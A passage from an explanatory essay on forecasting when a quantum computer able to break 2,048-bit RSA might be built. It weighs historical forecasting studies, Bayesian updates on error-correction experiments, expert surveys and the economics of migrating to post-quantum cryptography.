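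Expert opinion did badly in two of the studies. Wise found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy. In Mullins's sample, forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded only 16% of the time, compared with 48% for those that extended numerical trends. But all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 report by the research organisation RAND, so the low success rate may be specific to that report. Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This is only partly reassuring, because events that never happened have no date to compare with the prediction.

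Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for the funder Open Philanthropy, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that we can learn very little even from this evidence. He notes that many old forecasts are too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" with no stated level of accuracy. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who was 50% sure of each prediction, but a poor one for someone who was 90% sure. We also can't judge whether 37% or 76% is impressive without knowing how hard the questions were.

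These studies give good reason to distrust a confident prediction of a date more than ten years away, whether it comes from a supporter or a sceptic. They don't provide a success rate that anyone could apply to quantum computers.

### Forgotten projects and famous delays

The biggest flaw in the data on delays is that failures are missing. Gross and colleagues chose technologies that had succeeded, partly because these had better records. Suppose that people start work on 100 machines that physics allows, and that 30 reach the market after a median of 32 years while the other 70 never do. Studying only the successes would give a typical delay of 32 years, even though most of the machines never reached the market. The real proportion of failures is unknown, because most abandoned projects have no history like Mody's.

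Aaronson's two examples have the same flaw, because people eventually built both aeroplanes and computers. They support his limited point that ten years without a quantum computer was no reason to think it impossible, but they don't show that people will eventually build a machine that physics allows. Someone who took delays of 144 and 107 years as typical would not expect a quantum computer this century.

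Famous cases also make successful technologies seem slower to arrive than they usually are, because people remember the long waits and rarely mention quick successes in arguments about delay. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the principle of the laser in December 1958, and Theodore Maiman had one working in May 1960. The median delay among the five successes in the table of cases is 99 years, three times the median that Gross and colleagues found, partly because of this bias.

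One way to avoid both problems is to list technologies in advance and track them. The International Energy Agency (IEA) does this for 640 energy technologies, including ones that stall. According to the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), about 40% of the nearly 400 designs and components that were not yet on the market have moved up at least one stage since 2020, for example from a large prototype to a demonstration. Only 3% of all the technologies the agency tracks moved up two stages in five years. About 115 are on sale but have hardly been adopted, often because buyers see no reason to switch. Experts chose the technologies, so the list leaves out ideas they thought hopeless, but it still gives a much less favorable picture than a study of successes.

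An abandoned project isn't always a bad idea. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unleash the Unexpected for Radical Innovation* describes seven projects at the chemical company DuPont that managers had expected to fail because of low returns. Three became clear winners, including Tyvek, a tough material used in packaging and building. If DuPont had cancelled them, a historian would probably have counted all three as failures.

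### Choosing a comparison for quantum computing

People who agree about the physics may choose different comparisons because they have different obstacles in mind. Aaronson was answering critics who took slow progress as a sign that quantum computers were impossible, so he looked for ideas that were correct but ahead of their time. Kuperberg was thinking about the threshold and chose the reactor. Someone who doubts that there will be enough customers is more likely to think of IBM. In his first post against Kalai, Harrow accepted that a quantum computer might be built but prove too expensive for what it could do, or that someone might find fast classical methods for the same problems.

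For premise 4, the reactor and LIGO are the best guides. Google's and Quantinuum's experiments resemble Fermi's small piles because the codes improve as they grow. If that continues, progress could be fairly fast once someone pays for a large machine. If each larger machine instead reveals a new source of noise, progress will look more like LIGO's, which took decades of work on one disturbance after another. Neither comparison fits perfectly, since a reactor has to keep one number above 1, while a quantum computer has to keep many separate error rates low for days.

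Extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking is probably the closest match for premise 5. As with quantum computing, its developers had working demonstrations long before they had a machine that was bright, reliable and cheap enough to use. They succeeded partly because a few rich customers needed it badly. Quantum computing also has wealthy backers, but its customers are less certain.

How closely IBM's failure applies to quantum computers depends on what they are used for. In chemistry, they compete with classical simulation methods that keep improving, so an investor would have to guess how good those methods will be in 15 years, as IBM's committee had to do for silicon. In codebreaking, Shor's algorithm has no such competitor, so even a slow quantum computer would be far ahead. However, if the US government replaces its vulnerable encryption by 2035 as planned, there would be far fewer new messages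 for a machine finished in 2040 to break, though it could still read old ones that someone had recorded.

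## Turning the evidence into a forecast

A forecast has to specify a machine and a date. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2036, anyone will have built a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. Tests of quantum mechanics, experiments on error correction and the histories of other technologies all help to answer it, but they are evidence about different premises of the forecast.

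### Multiplying the premises

The machine will exist by then only if all five premises are true. The probability of this is a product:

P(machine) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(4 | 1, 2, 3) is the probability that real devices can have suitable noise, given that the first three premises are true. Physicists have already done the tests behind premise 1, and premise 3 is a theorem, so we can give both a probability of 1. That leaves three uncertain factors. The figures below illustrate the method and are not estimates.

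| | Premise 2 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 99% | 80% | 30% | 23.8% |
| More trust in quantum mechanics | 99.99% | 80% | 30% | 24.0% |
| Better prospects for engineering | 99% | 80% | 60% | 47.5% |
| Someone who shares Levin's doubts | 5% | 80% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Someone who shares Kalai's doubts | 99% | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

Raising premise 2 from 99% to 99.99% removes 99% of the remaining doubt about quantum mechanics but adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the forecast. Raising premise 5 from 30% to 60% doubles the forecast. Premise 2 can rise by at most one percentage point, so measuring the electron's magnetic moment to another decimal place would make no practical difference to the forecast.

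The success of quantum mechanics still matters a great deal to someone who doubts premise 2. If good evidence raised the fourth-row person's confidence in that premise from 5% to 99%, their forecast would rise about twentyfold. Most physicists became confident in premise 2 long ago.

The figure for premise 5 has to combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose resource estimates and company plans suggest a 50% chance of finishing by 2036, while the record of comparable technologies suggests 20%. A forecaster who gives the record twice as much weight as the estimates and plans gets (50% + 2 × 20%) / 3, or 30%. Equal weights give 35%. Forecasters have to choose the weights by judgment, and they may disagree about which technologies are comparable.

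A forecaster can easily count the same doubt twice. Premise 5 assumes that premise 4 is true, so a forecaster who has already lowered the probability of premise 4 because of correlated noise shouldn't lower that of premise 5 for the same reason. Splitting the engineering into many steps causes a similar error. Ten steps with a 90% chance each seem to give only 35% overall, but a team that has completed nine of them is probably competent and well funded, so its chance on the tenth should be higher than 90%.

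The factors also depend on the machine. For a fault-tolerant computer that factors 15 by November 2028, existing experiments test premises 2 and 4 at nearly the required size, and almost all the uncertainty is in premise 5.

### What one experiment changes

The 80% for premise 4 can illustrate how a forecaster might use an experiment. Suppose that before Google's 2024 result, in which larger surface codes had lower error rates, someone considered three possibilities. Noise might stay manageable in machines of any useful size. An obstacle might appear in codes of a hundred qubits or fewer, as Kalai expects. Or an obstacle might appear only in much larger machines.

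To apply Bayes's rule, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of the result in that case, then rescale the products so they add up to 100%.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of the result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise stays manageable | 60% | 80% | 0.480 | 80% |
| Early obstacle | 25% | 5% | 0.0125 | 2% |
| Late obstacle | 15% | 70% | 0.105 | 18% |

The chance in the first row is below 100% because the experiment could have failed for ordinary reasons, such as a badly made chip. An early obstacle would probably have spoiled the result, so the odds of manageable noise against an early obstacle rise from 2.4:1 to about 38:1. A late obstacle would hardly have affected a hundred-qubit chip, so the odds of manageable noise against a late obstacle rise only from 4:1 to about 4.6:1.

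The probability of a late obstacle rises from 15% to 18% because the experiment nearly rules out one of the other possibilities. With the other starting figures unchanged, the forecast for the codebreaking machine rises from about 18% to 24%.

Repeating the experiment on other machines of the same size would add little. If the obstacle appears only with thousands of qubits, no hundred-qubit machine will reveal it, so ten successes would not be ten independent pieces of evidence. Gidney also points out that ordinary errors can hide rare ones, which is another reason to make the first and third chances nearly equal.

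His proposed test, one error in a trillion logical operations, would be far more informative. Suppose a team had a 70% chance of passing if noise is manageable, but only a 5% chance if there is a late obstacle. Passing would then multiply the odds by 14, to about 64 to 1, which would raise the probability of premise 4 to about 98%. That alone would raise the forecast only to 29%, but the team would also have solved many of the problems behind premise 5.

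### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts about quantum computers go back thirty years, so some of their claims can now be checked. Haroche and Raimond argued in 1996 from the theory of decoherence. They were right that a large machine was a long way off, but they underrated error correction. Their proposed limit on gate accuracy has survived so far. In November 2025 Aaronson reported that Oxford Ionics had announced a record two-qubit gate fidelity of 99.99%, which means an error rate about 300 times the lowest they thought possible.

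Two US government roadmaps, from 2002 and 2004, set goals for 2012. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein discusses the earlier one in his blog post *As expensive as a plane flight* (cr.yp.to, 2025). The 2002 goal was to have several kinds of hardware complex enough for computer scientists to test their ideas on, which the roadmap described as "a desired outcome, not a prediction". The 2004 goal was for a machine of about 50 physical qubits to run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits, using the full range of fault-tolerant operations. The complete algorithms that Perlin and colleagues ran in 2026 are probably the first clear achievement of that goal, about 14 years late. Missing a goal is not the same as making a false prediction, but anyone who had planned around this one would have been badly misled.

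Dyakonov wrote in 2018 that optimistic experts expected useful quantum computers in 5 to 10 years, that cautious ones expected them in 20 to 30, and that people had been making similar predictions for 20 years. When Bernstein asked him for evidence, Dyakonov cited the 2002 roadmap, treating it as a forecast. So the joke that quantum computers are always ten years away is much less well documented than the same joke about fusion.

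In 2015 Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher who now runs a security company, published a forecast that gave a 1-in-7 chance that someone would break 2,048-bit RSA by 2026, and a 1-in-2 chance by 2031. Nobody has publicly broken it. This doesn't show that 1 in 7 was too high, since the forecast also implied a 6-in-7 chance that nobody would succeed by 2026.

Dyakonov forecast that nobody would build a practical general-purpose machine in the foreseeable future, drawing on engineering experience and analogies such as his reading donkey. The forecast has not been proved wrong, but he set no deadline for testing it. To support it, he wrote that researchers had never even discussed how precise the operations need to be. This was wrong, and readers soon pointed him to work on that question. He corrected the article on 30 November 2018.

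A few days later a committee of the US National Academies published a more precise forecast. As IEEE Spectrum reported that December, its 13 experts found it "highly unexpected" that anyone would build a machine able to break 2,048-bit RSA within a decade. One of them was the head of Google's quantum hardware work, who might have been expected to be optimistic. The committee based its forecast mainly on the state of the field and recent rates of progress, and declined to estimate when such a machine would be built. The forecast runs until late 2028 and will probably hold, though some experts now think it could be close.

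In 2020 Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel extrapolated the number of qubits and the gate error rates of existing machines. They estimated a less than 5% chance that superconducting qubits would achieve a basic demonstration of fault-tolerant computation before 2026, and a less than 5% chance that a machine could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number before 2039. Whether the first happened in time depends on what counts as a basic demonstration, because Google's 2024 logical qubit worked below the error-correction threshold but only stored information. The second forecast looks less safe than it did, because the estimated number of qubits needed has fallen about twentyfold. An extrapolation of hardware alone cannot account for that fall. Bernstein (2026) recalls that his 2023 slides warned against ignoring advances in algorithms.

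Extrapolating the wrong quantity can be worse than having no trend. The computer scientist Peter Gutmann argued in 2024 that quantum computers would take thousands of years to factor a 2,048-bit number, judging by the sizes of the numbers factored so far. Bernstein compares this to plotting the heights at which spacecraft had landed before 1959. Every landing had been on Earth, so the graph was flat until a probe reached the Moon. A graph of engine power would have been more useful. Quantum computers without error correction can factor only tiny numbers, but the record could jump within a few years once error correction works well.

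Error rates are better to follow. In an earlier post, *And yet quantum computing continues to progress*, Aaronson noted that the best two-qubit fidelities were about 99.9% and that the surface code should become practical at about 99.99%. He wrote that it would be surprising if people who really wanted hundreds of fault-tolerant qubits couldn't have them within a decade. The Oxford Ionics gate has since reached about 99.99%, but as far as Aaronson knew in 2025, nobody had shown such fidelity in a programmable machine with dozens of qubits.

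Kalai's predictions for small devices are the easiest to test. In 2013 slides that Bernstein quotes, Kalai conjectured that an encoded qubit always has at least some fixed probability δ of being wrong, however many physical qubits the code uses. Bernstein points out that Google's 2024 result doesn't quite refute this, because Kalai never said how large δ is. The result does limit δ, and the 2026 experiments limit it further. Lavasani and colleagues saw three failures in 29,000 runs, so for the states they tested, δ can hardly be much more than one in 10,000. A few more results like that would leave the conjecture with little practical meaning. Kalai's more recent conjecture about pairs of qubits still needs a separate test.

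Company roadmaps need careful reading. Infleqtion, which builds computers from neutral atoms, planned to have 10 logical qubits with error correction in 2026. Quantum Computing Report's *Infleqtion unveils new architecture to achieve 1000 logical qubits by 2030* describes the company as ahead of schedule with 12. But those 12 had only error detection and a correction for lost atoms, not the full error correction in the plan. The company's goal for 2030 is 1,000 logical qubits, more than 80 times as many.

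There are too few of these forecasts to say which method works best. Theory helped people decide what kind of machine to build, but Haroche and Raimond went wrong when they relied on it and left out a result that was only just emerging. Forecasts based on trends have been reasonably accurate over ten years or less, provided the forecaster tracked error rates and kept the target up to date. Forecasters who used analogies made the most confident statements, but the fewest of these can be checked.

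### Current forecasts

The longest-running survey of experts comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation. For the latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (March 2026), Mosca and Piani asked 26 specialists how likely someone is to build a machine that factors a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. The average answer was 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. Respondents choose from ranges such as 30–70%, so the lower average uses the bottom of each range and the higher one uses the top.

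The higher ten-year figure rose 15 points from 34% a year earlier. Ivezic (2026), a security consultant, warns in a commentary on the survey that two or three people changing their answers could produce a dramatic shift. With 26 respondents, though, even three people moving from the lowest range to the highest would add only about 11 points, which is less than the whole rise. A change in who replied might explain more of it, since the previous survey had 32 respondents. The ten-year window also moves forward by a year with each survey, which tends to raise the figure even if nobody changes their mind about the date.

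Ivezic's other criticisms are stronger. None of the respondents was based in China, and the survey closed before the lower resource estimates of March 2026 appeared. He would rather track measurable hardware capabilities, an approach he also promotes through his own tools. Mosca has a commercial interest too, because his company works on defences against quantum attacks.

Other forecasts disagree about the date. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, reports that hardware models and expert surveys differ by roughly a decade. It combines the two and puts most of the probability around the 2040s, with a real chance of an earlier arrival. Project Eleven (2026), a company concerned with the same threat, uses 2033 as its baseline. Bernstein gives an earlier date for a secret machine than for a public one.

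| Source | Date of forecast | Method | What it forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosca and Piani | March 2026 | Survey of 26 experts | Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number in 24 hours | 28–49% in 10 years, 51–70% in 15 |
| Bernstein | 2023, restated April 2026 | Personal estimate | Breaking 2,048-bit RSA | 50% by 2029 in secret, 50% by 2032 in public |
| *Quantum Horizon* | June 2026 | Hardware models and surveys combined | A threat to cryptocurrencies | Centred on the 2040s |
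| Project Eleven | May 2026 | Company scenario | Codebreaking | Baseline of 2033 |
| Kalshi, a prediction market | January 2026 | Prices set by traders | A "useful" quantum computer | About 40% by 2030 |

The Kalshi price is hard to compare with the others because a useful machine might not be able to break codes. Experts in DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative examine whether any company's design could produce, by 2033, a machine worth more than it costs to build and run. The programme publishes no probability. A company that advances has persuaded the reviewers that its plan deserves further scrutiny, which is useful evidence about premise 5 but much weaker than a working machine would be.

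A fault-tolerant machine that factored 15 before the 2028 election would fulfil the "live possibility" Aaronson described in November 2025, although his statements are often quoted as forecasts of codebreaking. When a reader asked for the error rate, the number of logical qubits and the number to be factored, he said only that the numbers factored would include 15 and declined to guess further.

That milestone appears to be close but not yet reached. Aaronson wrote in *Staggering toward quantum fault-tolerance* (2023) that first demonstrations of Shor's algorithm on encoded qubits should now be possible. Infleqtion has since used logical qubits to run a pre-compiled version, a circuit simplified in advance for one particular case. *Demonstrating advantages of dynamic quantum circuits on a hybrid superconducting qubit-cavity processor* (August 2026) reported a more general version that factored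 15 with six different starting values. That experiment was designed to test circuits that measure a qubit partway through and use the result to choose the next operation, not fault tolerance. Perlin and colleagues used fault-tolerant parts throughout, but for other algorithms.

Aaronson passed on a much bolder view in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* (April 2026). He wrote that some of the people he trusts most on hardware and error correction thought a quantum computer able to break codes that are in actual use should be possible by around 2029. He added that they might be too optimistic and that "I'm not a timing guy." Earlier that month he had guessed that the new resource estimates might bring the unknown date forward by perhaps a year. Because he was reporting other people's expectations, his warning is informative but hard to turn into a probability.

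### Deciding without a date

In June 2026 the US government brought forward its main deadline for replacing encryption that a large quantum computer could break. One reason given in the order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), is that adversaries may be collecting encrypted information now to read once they have such a computer. The most important systems must change how they agree on secret keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign messages by the end of 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). The previous target was 2035 (Kim, *Trump Quantum Orders Set 2031 Deadline, Cite 'Harvest Now' Threat*, 2026). Google's own deadline is 2029.

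These deadlines make sense even if nobody knows when the machine will arrive. Suppose that switching now costs an organisation $1 million more than waiting, and that having its codes broken would cost $20 million. Switching now is worthwhile if the probability of a break exceeds 1/20, or 5%. Two people who put that probability at 15% and 50% should therefore both choose to switch now, even though they disagree strongly about quantum computers.

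An investor who puts $1 billion into a project that returns $3 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails will break even on average if the probability of success is 33%. The investment would lose money on average at 23.8%, the probability given by the starting figures in the first table, but make money at the more optimistic 47.5%. The investor therefore needs a much better forecast than the organisation that is replacing its encryption.

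The case for switching is stronger when data must stay secret for a long time. Mosca's rule adds the years the data must stay secret to the years the switch will take. If the total is longer than the time until a codebreaking machine exists, some data will be exposed. If a hospital must keep medical records private for ten years and needs five years to switch, the machine has to be at least 15 years away to avoid exposure. The experts in the 2026 report thought the machine was more likely than not to arrive sooner.

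Signatures are less urgent in one respect, because an attacker can't use a future machine to forge a payment today, but they may take longer to replace. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, explains that the new signatures are much larger than the old ones and don't fit well into existing systems. He had planned to recommend taking time to redesign those systems, but changed his mind after the March estimates. He thinks the decision depends on whether people can be sure that no codebreaking machine will exist by 2030, and that a non-expert has no good basis for putting the chance of one below 1%.

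Valsorda's standard is too strict if it requires complete certainty, which nobody can have about any technology. Comparing the costs is a better test, and it can include the risk that a rushed replacement has flaws. Experience so far suggests that at least the change to new keys is manageable. By January 2025, a third of the connections handled by Cloudflare, which serves a large share of the world's websites, used the new methods. Schneier (2026) welcomed Google's deadline even though he doesn't expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near 2029, because he thinks it is always good to be able to change encryption easily.

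The decision would change for someone who had good reason to think the machines will never work. In the first table, people who share Levin's or Kalai's doubts give forecasts below 2%, under the 5% needed in the example. Bernstein examines several arguments of this kind and asks whether a reader could find the mistake from each argument itself if its conclusion were false.

He begins with one of his own, from the early 2000s, when he hoped that RSA would survive. Shor's paper didn't state how much energy the algorithm would use, so he thought the energy might grow exponentially with the length of the number being factored. He later recognised this as wishful thinking. By the end of 2002 he had concluded that published designs kept the number of qubits, the number of steps and the energy per step within reasonable limits. He still hoped for an obstacle, but decided that a "maybe" was no excuse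 for failing to prepare, and the following year he coined the term "post-quantum cryptography".

Bernstein's reply to Kalai compares quantum error correction with Wi-Fi. A laptop adds redundancy to its signal so that the receiver can correct errors. In principle, bursts of radio noise could always arrive in a pattern that defeats the correction, but nobody expects this without an explanation of what would cause it. Kalai can answer that Wi-Fi doesn't use entanglement, which is where he expects error correction to fail, but he has yet to propose a mechanism.

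Such criticism removes reasons to be confident that the machine is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one by 2032. Bernstein's own dates therefore need separate support.

Some people accept that a codebreaking quantum computer may be built but think there will be time to react. In a 2023 essay, Edward Parker argued that such a machine probably wouldn't stay secret, since it would take a lot of money, talent and electricity. Bernstein disagrees. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency was already paying for research on quantum attacks more than a decade ago, as part of an $80 million programme. Bernstein's median estimate is that attackers are three years ahead of the public. In the Global Risk Institute survey, most experts who answered a similar question thought that hidden work could shift the date by two years or more. Even a public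 warning several years in advance would come too late to protect data that someone has already recorded and that must stay secret for ten years.
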